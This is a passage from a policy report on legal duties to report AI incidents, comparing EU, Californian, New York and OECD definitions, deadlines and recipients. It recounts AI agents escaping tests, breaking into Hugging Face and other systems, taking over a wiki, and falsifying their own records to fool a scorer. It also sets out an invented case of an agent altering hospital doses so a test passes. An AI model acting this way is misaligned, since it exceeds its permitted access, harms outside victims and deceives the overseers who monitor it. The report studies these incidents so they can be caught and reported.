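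The upper limits on when governments learned of the incidents are the dates on which officials could have read the news or, for DseWiki, the date on which the Commission confirmed that it had a report.

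## Defining a reportable incident

A reporting duty depends on how it defines an incident, because a company's staff must decide quickly whether to report an event. European and American laws mostly define reportable events by the harm they have caused. In 2026 AI agents broke into companies and took over a wiki, but they didn't kill or injure anyone, so most of what they did fell below the legal thresholds or close to them.

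### The EU's "serious incident"

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

Article 3(49) contains the definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

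- someone's death, or serious damage to their health
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- a breach of EU-law duties meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death is enough to make an incident reportable, and the word "indirectly" allows a fairly loose causal link. The rest of the definition is harder to apply. DLA Piper finds many of the terms vague or undefined. Disruption must be irreversible as well as serious, so a large blackout that engineers repaired the next day might not count. The fundamental-rights outcome has no qualifier such as "serious", so read literally it could cover a minor breach of data-protection law. The Commission's draft guidance for high-risk AI systems narrows it to significant interference with rights on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman.

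The definition also doesn't fit general-purpose models well. It refers to "an AI system", meaning a working product, while Article 55 applies to the developer of the model inside that product. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the draft guidance assumes an incident involves one system and one occurrence, although agents can cause harm together through many small actions. DseWiki closely fits this description, because none of its 14,666 edits was worth reporting alone.

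Article 3(49) does not mention cyberattacks. The Commission has stated in guidelines that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that the guidelines aren't binding.

### California's "critical safety incident"

SB 53 relies on a list. A developer must report any of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
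2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and it must show that the catastrophic risk has materially increased.

The law calls a risk catastrophic if a developer could foresee a real chance that its model would play a significant part in one incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or did more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or the equivalent of a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or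 user.

These conditions lead to odd results. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the best model in the world, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first item until someone was hurt. If an agent stole $900 million by itself, that would not be reportable either, unless the agent had deceived its developer in the way the fourth item describes.

The fourth item is the only one that doesn't require actual harm. It sensibly exempts evaluations, because red teamers deliberately provoke deception and would otherwise trigger a report whenever they succeeded. Even outside evaluations, deception is reportable only if the developer connects it to a possible catastrophe. If a model deletes a few log entries to hide a mistake, the company can easily conclude that the risk of 50 deaths hasn't changed.

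The state concluded that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and later signed the narrower SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047. That bill would have covered a model that autonomously did something no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack fits the first condition well, but lawyers would have argued about whether it demonstrably increased that risk.

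### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027, so no company has had to report anything under them yet. Fischer and Presta find that both laws use essentially California's definition of a reportable incident, with a shorter deadline for reporting, and that no AI breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a test like SB 1047's. It covered autonomous behavior, the escape of model weights and critical failures of a developer's controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. A developer can now use much the same procedure in three states, which saves effort, but all three laws omit the same events.

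Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires a company to report that its AI has broken out of a test. Listed companies have to tell investors about material cybersecurity incidents, but that rule concerns breaches of their own systems and would not obviously apply if a company's agents broke into someone else's.

### The OECD definition and the map of twenty jurisdictions

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, publishes non-binding definitions that give governments a common vocabulary. Its definition of a "serious AI incident" closely resembles the EU's but adds serious harm to communities and breaches of labor and intellectual property rights. It is also broader in two ways that matter for agents. It covers harm from the development of AI as well as its use, and it allows for a series of events involving several systems. The OECD separately defines a "serious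 AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident.

Schwab and colleagues used the OECD's serious-incident definition to search for reporting duties in 20 jurisdictions. Their August 2026 paper contains 105 records on the subject. Of these, 27 are provisions that impose or recommend some form of reporting, and 78 are confirmed absences, where a completed search found nothing. Counted by jurisdiction rather than by record, half of the sample has no reporting duty of its own. EU law covers two of these ten, France and Germany. The other eight have no duty at all: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates.

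Most of the 27 provisions are also incomplete. Schwab and colleagues argue that an enforceable duty needs someone to report to, a trigger, a time limit and a consequence for failing to report. Nineteen of the provisions state no consequence. Outside the EU, no provider in the sample is yet under a binding duty to report serious AI incidents.

Some countries take reports of AI incidents through channels built for financial crime, data breaches or cyberattacks. This is quick and inexpensive, but the channels keep their original reporting criteria. An AI incident that exposes no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment may not have to be reported, however alarming it is. One way around this is to expand the criteria, as India's cybersecurity agency did when it added AI-assisted exploitation to the events that companies must report under an existing duty.

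The survey doesn't cover the United States or China. It also leaves out defense and national security, where governments often keep the rules secret. It is still good evidence that a company whose AI agent attacks a business in Toronto or Zurich probably has no AI-specific duty to tell the Canadian or Swiss government.

### Hugging Face and DseWiki under each definition

The table applies the definitions to the two OpenAI incidents as if every law had been in force at the time. It does not cover whether the EU's research exemption applies.

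| Definition | Hugging Face | DseWiki |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(49) | Disputed; the best fit is serious harm to property | Probably not reportable |
| California, SB 53 | Not reportable, according to the state; deception is the best counterargument | Not reportable; no injury and no sign of catastrophic risk |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Probably the same result as in California | Probably the same result as in California |
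| US federal law | No clear duty | No clear duty |
| OECD serious incident | Disputed, as under the AI Act | Probably not; the harm to the wiki's community was small |
| OECD serious hazard | Probably yes | Arguable |

Lawyers disagree about whether EU law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Lawfare, 2026) that it did, but that similar events in future may not have to be reported. Fischer and Presta think the definition of a reportable incident arguably does not cover the attack, since it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property.

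Whether the attack was a serious incident under Article 3(49) depends largely on whether a compromised computer system counts as harmed property. The Commission's guidelines support reporting, as does the Code of Practice, which lists serious cybersecurity breaches among the events signatories report. OpenAI signed the Code, so it was right to report the attack however a court would interpret Article 3(49). The case for reporting would be weaker for a company that had not signed, or for an intrusion that did less damage.

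DseWiki is harder to fit into the definition. In *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026), the compliance trainer Bas Hennis argued that DseWiki fell below the threshold. OpenAI filed a serious incident report anyway. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) notes that the Commission has not disclosed which provision the report was filed under.

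It is useful when companies report more than the law requires, but regulators can't rely on it. OpenAI reported the takeover of a dormant wiki. Its models had also escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a registry of software packages, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had not filed a formal report about that incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, says the Act required a report, while Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be.

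California's conclusion about Hugging Face is probably correct, but the fourth item on its list makes it less obvious. The agents falsified parts of some of their own records to fool the scorer. The exception for evaluations may not apply, because the test was designed to make agents hack, not to make them deceive OpenAI. The argument that the incident is reportable fails mainly on the last condition, because small falsifications in a hacking test don't clearly demonstrate a greater risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A state that wants reports of models tampering with their records needs to drop that condition.

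### Does the EU's research exemption cover escapes?

The AI Act may not apply to an event even if it is serious enough to report. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. OpenAI's agents were taking tests when they attacked Hugging Face. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He considers it a stretch to say that an agent's escape counts as putting it into service.

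Four members of the European Parliament share this reading but regret the result. One of them, Brando Benifei, led the negotiations on the Act. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports their warning that the gap leaves Europeans "unprotected".

The Commission disagrees. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. It told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired.

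The Act's wording mostly supports Scannell. Its recital on research repeats that the Act should not apply to product testing before release, and BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* quotes a similar exception in the definition of a general-purpose model. Article 2(8) does not end the exemption when a model escapes. It does exclude testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act uses that term for planned trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned no such trial. The virus comparison is a good argument that the law should cover escapes, but a weaker argument that it already does.

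The Commission has better arguments. The exemption covers testing, and an attack on an outside company is not obviously still testing just because it began in a test. The Act also requires developers to notify the Commission once they know a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen before training ends. That duty would make little sense if nothing in the Act applied before release.

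The exemption also ends when the model goes on sale, because a test of a model that customers already use isn't "prior to" its placement on the market. Two identical intrusions could therefore have different legal consequences if the launch came between them. Apollo Research argues that the Act can apply even before a model goes on sale, once the developer deploys it internally. This would cover agents that write a company's code, but it applies less clearly to an agent that the company is only testing.

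The exemption probably protects a developer whose unreleased model escapes from a genuine test, but it probably gives much less protection if the model is already on sale or doing real work inside the company. No court has ruled on this. Legislators could settle the question with one sentence that ends the exemption when a model acts without permission on people or computers outside the developer's control.

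Both companies avoided the dispute by telling the Commission about the summer's intrusions before they told the public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The officials it cites describe these briefings as voluntary. A company that had not told the Commission would now have a reasonable legal argument for not doing so.

### Choosing what triggers a report

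A legislature could require reports only after harm, as most current laws do. Companies can usually establish whether someone died, and the authority receives few reports. But whether an incident is reportable then depends largely on luck. Mythos 5's malicious software package ran on 15 real systems. If one of them had controlled a hospital's equipment, the same mistake might have injured patients and become reportable in California. For a government trying to learn what models do, the model's behavior matters more than which systems it affected.

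The alternative is to require a report when an event shows a risk of harm. This brings earlier warnings, but someone has to judge the risk, usually the developer. Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, call this "detection asymmetry", meaning that the developer both sees the evidence and decides whether to escalate it. Under a test such as "materially increased catastrophic risk", a cautious legal department could easily decide against reporting.

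Legislators can reduce this discretion by naming observable events that indicate risk. A workable list might require a report whenever:

- an agent acts on a computer, account or website outside its test environment in a way its developer has not permitted
- a model falsifies or deletes records that its developer uses to monitor it, except in a test of that behavior
- a model's weights leave the developer's control, whether a person or a model moved them
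- a model gains access inside the company that nobody gave it, and uses that access

A company could check each of these criteria from its logs, without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face incident would meet at least the first two. The DseWiki incident would meet the first, because the agents had no permission to post. The last criterion matters because some of the most informative incidents may affect only the company itself. OpenAI's agents also compromised the company's own infrastructure in July, and a rule requiring an outside victim would not have covered this.

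Legislators can combine a list with a general test by requiring reports of every listed event and of any other event that causes serious harm. A list alone will miss harms nobody thought of, while a general test alone leads to arguments such as the one over "serious harm to property". The supervising agency should be able to add to the list by regulation, since a legislature may take years to amend a statute. The law should also let a company treat related events as one incident, because otherwise many small actions by many agents will never reach any threshold.

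Whether an incident is reportable should depend less on where the model was running than it does in the EU. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development and storage as well as its use, so SB 53 applies inside the company, but an incident mostly has to cause an injury before it is reportable. The EU's threshold for harm is lower, but its rules may exempt anything that happens before release. A law with California's scope and a lower threshold for harm would have covered most of what happened in 2026.

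### A second tier for near misses

Some events, most clearly near misses, deserve a report but not an emergency response. Suppose an agent obtains the password to a hospital network and then stops because it runs out of time. Nobody is harmed, but only by chance, and other developers may be running agents under the same conditions.

The strongest argument for collecting near misses is that they are much more common than disasters, so a government that waits for disasters will have very few cases to learn from, and each will have done serious harm. Near misses also reveal causes that companies have in common. Anthropic's three intrusions all came from one misunderstanding about internet access, and other developers could have checked their own test environments as soon as they heard of it.

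The AI Act does not mention near misses, but the Code of Practice does. Hennis identifies three measures that involve them. Signatories reassess their whole safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. They use information about near misses when they look for systemic risks. They may also have to update the report on a model after a near miss. The frontier developers that signed the Code should therefore already be tracking near misses.

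Providers do not have to report every near miss to the AI Office. According to Schwab and colleagues, a near miss matters under the Code only if the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that it has materially undermined the case for the model's safety. Even then, the AI Office would learn of it soonest from an updated safety document, not an incident report. South Korea's voluntary guidelines for financial companies are stricter, calling for a report as soon as an AI incident that could threaten the wider system may occur. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report near misses anywhere in their sample.

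The main objection to a lower tier is that it would flood the authority with trivial reports and bury the important ones. This objection has some merit. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in ten evaluation runs. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, so it alone would have produced about 700 reports if each agent's misbehavior required its own. Companies that fear penalties might also report everything to avoid being accused of hiding something.

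Grouping incidents by cause would prevent most of the flood of reports. Anthropic's three intrusions, for example, would have needed only one report. If ten developers each filed 20 near misses a week, far more than Anthropic's search of its test runs suggests, the authority would receive 10,400 reports a year. Reading them at half an hour each would take 5,200 hours, or about three full-time jobs. The AI Office, with around 125 staff, could read the reports but investigate only a few.

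A lower tier therefore needs a lighter procedure. Companies could send periodic summaries of events grouped by cause, with full descriptions only of those that reveal something new. Companies also need a narrower definition than "could have caused serious harm", which fits almost any mistake by a capable agent. A practical rule would depend on what stopped the event. If a safeguard stopped it as intended, the company would record the event and report the total number of such cases. If chance, an outsider or the model's own change of course stopped it, the company would describe what happened.

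By this rule, the DseWiki and Hugging Face incidents were more than near misses, because both caused damage. Under the list above, they would go in the upper tier or, if legislators wanted to reserve that tier for graver harm, at the top of the lower one. Either way, a government would have learned of them without anyone having to decide whether a German wiki was property or how seriously the agents had harmed it.

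### Reports about models and reports about users

Laws on AI incidents should not try to cover a different kind of warning, in which a company tells the police that a user may be planning violence. A lawsuit against OpenAI over the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, claims that the company should have given such a warning. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier because of violent content. Staff considered contacting the police, but the company decided the case did not meet its threshold for doing so.

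None of the definitions in this section would have led to that warning. The shooting might count as a serious incident under the AI Act's definition if the model contributed to it, even indirectly. But the duty to report would have begun only after people had died, and the report would have gone to an office in Brussels that supervises models. SB 53 might not apply, because no weights were stolen, the developer didn't lose control of its model, and the number of victims was well below 50.

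The two kinds of report should also contain different information. The police need a name, a location and the threatening messages before anyone gets hurt. An AI regulator needs to know which model the person used, what it answered and whether its safeguards worked, but usually does not need the person's identity. If one form served both purposes, the regulator would accumulate private conversations of people who had committed no crime.

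False alarms about people do more harm than false alarms about models. A regulator that reads an unnecessary report about a model loses half an hour, but a user who is wrongly reported may have armed officers sent to their home. Suppose a service has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning serious violence, and its filters catch all 1,000 but wrongly flag 0.1% of everyone else. The police would receive about a million innocent names, or roughly 1,000 for each dangerous person. Human reviewers can greatly reduce that number, but only by applying a much stricter threshold than anyone would want for reports about models. A rule for police warnings should therefore require a credible threat of serious violence, while a rule for reporting near misses should cover events in which nobody was in immediate danger.

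One case can require reports to both the police and the regulator. If a model helped a user plan an attack, the company should give the police the user's details at once and separately tell the regulator how the safeguards failed.

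## Setting deadlines, contents and recipients

After defining a reportable incident, legislators must decide how soon a company has to report it, what the report must contain and who should receive it. A warning meant to stop an attack can be three sentences long, but it has to arrive within hours, at an office that is staffed day and night. An explanation of why the attack happened may take months to prepare.

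### What starts the clock

A deadline can run from the event, from when the company becomes aware of it, or from when the company has enough facts to believe it happened. Counting from the event is simple, but companies often could not comply. Anthropic found its April intrusion in late July, so a 15-day limit would have expired more than two months before anyone at the company knew. Counting from awareness is fairer, but it gives companies a reason not to look for incidents, because the reporting period never begins for a developer that never searches its logs.

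The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it, but its definitions do not include "discover". A September 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly, however, gives the limit as 15 days "of the incident". In an article carried by Mondaq in January 2026, lawyers advised companies to define the word themselves, because discovery triggers the deadline.

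A company that defines for itself when the reporting period starts can choose a late moment, such as the day its lawyers finish their analysis. In the wiki takeover, some of OpenAI's staff may have known about the incident well before its leaders did. If SB 53 had covered the incident, the company could have argued that the period started when its leaders found out.

New York's RAISE Act, as published by the State Senate, gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred, or after learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A slow legal review therefore doesn't postpone the deadline. Governor Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the 72-hour rule a marked departure from California's law.

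Under the EU's Code of Practice, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, reporting deadlines run from the day a company becomes aware that its model was involved in a serious incident. The Code also covers cases in which the company only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm.

The report form should record each date separately, whichever starting point legislators choose for the deadline, so that authorities can see whether a company was slow to notice an incident or slow to decide that it was reportable. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft form for AI products in sensitive uses, has separate fields for the date of the incident, the date the company detected it and the date the company realized that it was reportable.

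### Early notice and full explanation

Anthropic began notifying the victims of its models' intrusions four days after starting its review, whereas METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure. If warnings and explanations had the same deadline, companies would have to guess at causes to meet a three-day limit, while a 40-day limit would leave victims without a warning for weeks.

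The EU's NIS 2 directive, which covers the cybersecurity of important services, requires companies to report significant incidents in stages. *Incident notification under NIS 2*, a guide from Luxembourg's regulator, ILR, explains the deadlines. A company sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, even if it cannot yet define the impact. It sends a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report within a month of that notification.

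Reporting under the Code of Practice also happens in stages. After the initial report, a company updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then has 60 days to file a final report. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The company decides when it has done this, so it could leave a case open for years, but it would have to keep sending updates.

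California and New York require only one report per incident. A developer may amend the report when it learns more but does not have to, so it could send a few sentences and never explain the cause.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Limit for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "Discovering" a critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Discovering that risk | 24 hours, to any appropriate authority |
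| RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours |
| RAISE Act, imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Discovering that risk | 24 hours, to any appropriate authority |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Not specified | "Without undue delay" |
| Code of Practice: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2 days |
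| Code of Practice: serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of weights | Same | 5 days |
| Code of Practice: death | Same | 10 days |
| Code of Practice: serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights duties | Same | 15 days |

The Code allows ten days to report a death and five to report a cyberattack. The limits seem to reflect how quickly other people may need to act and how long it takes to establish a cause, rather than how serious the harm is. Ten days is reasonable for one unusual death, but far too long if a model is giving thousands of people the same lethal advice. The Code has no faster limit for a continuing danger to life.

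The two states have a 24-hour rule, but it covers only critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk, and most events qualify as critical safety incidents only after someone is hurt. If an AI agent is out of control in a hospital's network but has not yet injured anyone, its developer may not have to report it at all.

### The 72-hour rules for data breaches and cyberattacks

New York's deadline matches the EU's deadline for reporting breaches of personal data. Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus* describes a proposal to extend the EU deadline to 96 hours and require reports only for breaches likely to create a high risk for individuals. The member states backed both changes on October 21, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The changes are not yet law, and the Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports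 that negotiations will begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

The American rule for critical infrastructure is not in force either. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but it depends on a regulation from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA sent the final version to the White House on October 1, 2026, and it was still under review on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. Companies would have 72 hours to report an incident after reasonably believing that it had occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. MeriTalk lists industry concerns about scope, cost and overlap with other duties, but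 not about the number of hours.

Unlike AI laws, these rules require the organization that suffers the incident to report it. If an AI agent breaks into a power company, the company reports the break-in to CISA but may not know that an AI was responsible.

### One invented incident through every clock

Suppose a Californian developer uses agents to repair software. The agents run on a model already sold in Europe, so most of the dispute over the AI Act's research exemption doesn't arise. One agent finds a password in a test file, logs in to the systems of a hospital group with sites in New York and Luxembourg, and changes patients' medication doses. All times are in UTC.

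- **Monday, March 1, 2027, 02:00:** The agent changes the records.
- **March 1, 09:00:** The hospital notices, shuts the system down and suspects criminals.
- **Wednesday, March 3, 18:00:** An engineer at the developer finds the intrusion in the agent's logs and stops the agents. The company then spends two days trying to reach the right person at the hospital.
- **Friday, March 5, 18:00:** The hospital tells the developer that a wrong dose has seriously injured a patient. The developer's logs show altered records that the hospital has not found, so other patients are still in danger.
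- **Friday, March 12, 18:00:** The developer's lawyers conclude that this was a critical safety incident.
- **Friday, April 30:** The developer completes its corrective measures.

The table assumes that CISA's rule is in force by March and covers the hospital, and that each party reports on the last permitted day.

| Who reports | Recipient and report | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Luxembourg's cybersecurity regulator, early warning | Tuesday, March 2, 09:00 |
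| Hospital | The same regulator, full notification; the data-protection authority; CISA | Thursday, March 4, 09:00 |
| Developer | An authority that can protect the patients, under both state laws | Saturday, March 6, 18:00 |
| Developer | New York's AI office | Monday, March 8, 18:00 |
| Developer | EU AI Office, initial report | Monday, March 8 |
| Developer | Cal OES | Between March 16 and March 27 |
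| Hospital | Luxembourg's cybersecurity regulator, final report | April 4 |
| Developer | EU AI Office, interim report | April 5 |
| Developer | EU AI Office, final report | June 29 |

The Code would allow 15 days to report the injury alone, but the cyberattack shortens the limit to five days. California's deadline depends on what "discovering" means. It is March 16 if the 15 days run from the intrusion, as in the Assembly analysis, March 18 if they run from the engineer's discovery, March 20 if they run from the news of the injury, and March 27 if they run from the lawyers' conclusion.

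The final report reaches the AI Office 120 days after the intrusion, which is acceptable for a root-cause analysis if someone acted on the earlier notices.

### Many reports about one event

The invented incident produces eleven reports to seven bodies, and could easily produce more. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that listed companies must also tell the Securities and Exchange Commission about some incidents within days, and that cleared defense contractors have 72 hours to tell the Department of War.

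Duplication wastes time, but the more serious problem is that nobody may connect the reports. By Thursday three authorities know that someone has attacked a hospital, but none of them knows about the agent. The AI Office learns about the agent the following Monday, and none of these rules requires anyone to compare the report it received with the hospital's.

A common form would help with both problems without requiring legislators to merge the laws. Every authority could accept the same first page, listing the times, the affected organization and the network addresses involved, and then add its own questions. The hospital and the developer could use a shared case number once they had found each other. CISA's new form for cyber incidents, released on November 9, 2026, already uses a standard vocabulary for attack techniques so that analysts can spot connections between reports.

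Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act* describes the European Commission's original plan for a single entry point for reports under five sets of EU rules on data and security. These do not include the AI Act, so the plan leaves out AI incidents. The member states would replace the single entry point with a national one in each country.

In the United States, CIRCIA would excuse a company from reporting to CISA if it has already reported to another federal agency that has an agreement to share reports with CISA. California and New York would both let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on AI incidents, if one ever exists. New York would then require the developer to send the state a copy of each report at the same time as the federal filing, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. California's law, in the version on Counsel Stack, accepts a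 federal rule under which the state receives nothing. New York's approach is better, because sending a copy takes almost no effort and a state that doesn't receive the report cannot warn its hospitals.

### What a report should contain

The Commission published its template for general-purpose models on November 4, 2025. Its fields follow the Code of Practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under the Code, the initial report covers:

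1. when the incident started and ended, or the best estimate
2. the harm, and who suffered it
3. the chain of events
4. the model involved
5. the material that shows the model's involvement
6. what the company has done or will do
7. what it recommends that the authorities do

The final report adds a root-cause analysis, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. It also describes related patterns from the company's monitoring, such as near misses, and lists anything the company doesn't yet know.

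California and New York ask only for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the model was in internal use. A developer can answer all four without naming the model or the victim. The question about internal use is good, though, and the European list doesn't include it.

The European template may also need a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which act legal would have expected. The Commission's draft form for high-risk systems has such a field. The Commission also seeks to align that form with the OECD's common reporting framework, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*. Shared categories would let governments outside the EU compare cases.

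None of these lists specifically includes the details that other defenders need, such as the accounts and addresses an agent used. They also omit whether the agent could have altered the evidence, which matters because the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified some of their own records.

A useful initial report can still be short. This one, for the invented incident, adds those details to the European items.

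| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Initial report, March 8; next update by April 5 |
| Dates | Intrusion March 1, 02:00; found March 3, 18:00; injury known March 5, 18:00 |
| Harm | One patient seriously injured; doses changed for 40 others |
| Events | Agent found a hospital password in a test file, logged in and changed doses so that a software test would pass |
| Model | Name and version; on sale since January; agent in internal use |
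| Evidence | Agent's transcript; hospital's own server logs, which the agent could not alter, show the same times |
| Response | Agents stopped March 3; list of changed records sent to the hospital March 5 |
| Advice to authorities | Tell other users of this software to change their passwords |
| Technical details | Accounts and network addresses attached |
| Not yet known | Why network limits failed; whether other agents used the password |

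The entry on the company's response should name actions and dates. When the Commission confirmed it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki takeover, its spokesman Thomas Regnier insisted that a report cannot be a mere formality and must describe the planned measures precisely, according to Bénin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné* (2026). A general statement such as "We are strengthening our safeguards" would not be precise enough.

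### Who should receive it

California and New York both first planned to involve the attorney general in reporting. An earlier analysis for the California State Assembly describes a reporting system run by the attorney general, a job that later went to Cal OES. New York gave the reports to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Companies will be guarded in what they report to an official who can sue them over it. The change only partly solves this problem, because New York's office must consider passing reports on to the attorney general.

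An emergency office such as Cal OES is used to urgent work and to dealing with police, hospitals and utilities, but it has little experience in working out why a model might deceive its developer. CAISI, which is part of a standards body, has testers who know the models, but it has no emergency role and cannot compel answers to follow-up questions.

A regulator such as the EU AI Office can compel answers, but because it can also impose fines, companies will be as guarded with it as they would be with an attorney general. A security agency such as CISA can compare an AI agent's attack with thousands of ordinary ones and, as CISA official Chris Butera put it, "warn potential targets". It would be much less help with a report that a chatbot had taught someone to culture a pathogen.

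The best arrangement is probably a single intake desk, staffed around the clock, that must send a copy of each report to the government's model testers and the regulator within hours. In the United States, CISA could run the desk and CAISI could analyze the reports. California has partly done this by placing its reporting portal with its Cybersecurity Integration Center, whose staff should at least be able to recognize an intrusion.

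### Triage and onward warnings

The first person to read a report needs to know whether anyone is in danger, whether the agent or attacker is still active, who else is exposed, and whether the harm could become irreversible. That person doesn't need to know why the incident happened. Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, found that neither SB 53 nor the EU rules provide a way to escalate a case because the harm could be irreversible. If a model's weights are stolen, for example, nobody may be hurt for months, but the developer can never get every copy back. An intake desk should treat such a theft as urgently as a danger to life.

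In the hypothetical incident, the desk would call the hospital on Saturday about the altered doses. It would then search recent cyber reports, find the hospital's notification to CISA and tell investigators that criminals were not responsible. By Sunday it could warn other users of the same software.

The company also needs a prompt reply. Under the EU's cybersecurity rules, the authority responds to an early warning within 24 hours where possible. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' reports but sets no time limit. Cal OES can choose whether to review reports from the public.

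The state laws are weakest at passing warnings on. Both laws let officials share reports within government, but neither names victims or other developers as recipients. SB 53 also does not require a developer to notify an organization harmed by its model. Officials could presumably still issue a warning that didn't reproduce the report, but they are not required to.

Anthropic might not have searched its logs in July if OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack only to a confidential state portal. A warning can be useful without naming the company or the victim. Advice to check whether test environments described as offline can reach the internet would have been enough for Anthropic to find all three of its intrusions.

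Victims should hear about an incident first, on the same day if possible. The developer usually has the details victims need, but an authority may find it easier to reach them. Other developers could receive an anonymous warning within a day or two, and the public could learn the details once the victims have fixed the weakness.

California's reporting system was not ready when the duty to report began. In late January 2026, Cal OES offered only contact details, according to the lawyers' article on Mondaq. It now has a secure portal for confidential reports, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

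Cal OES must also send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives the first due date as January 1, 2027. The first report may contain very little, since the state concluded that even the Hugging Face attack was not reportable. There are also so few frontier developers that it would be hard to describe one or two incidents without revealing the company involved. New York's yearly reports begin in 2028 and will include any changes to the law that the New York office recommends.

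## Getting truthful reports

A developer that reports an incident gives plaintiffs, journalists and competitors something to use against it. If it keeps quiet, others may never find out. Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach in July 2026 had noticed that the company's models had broken in.

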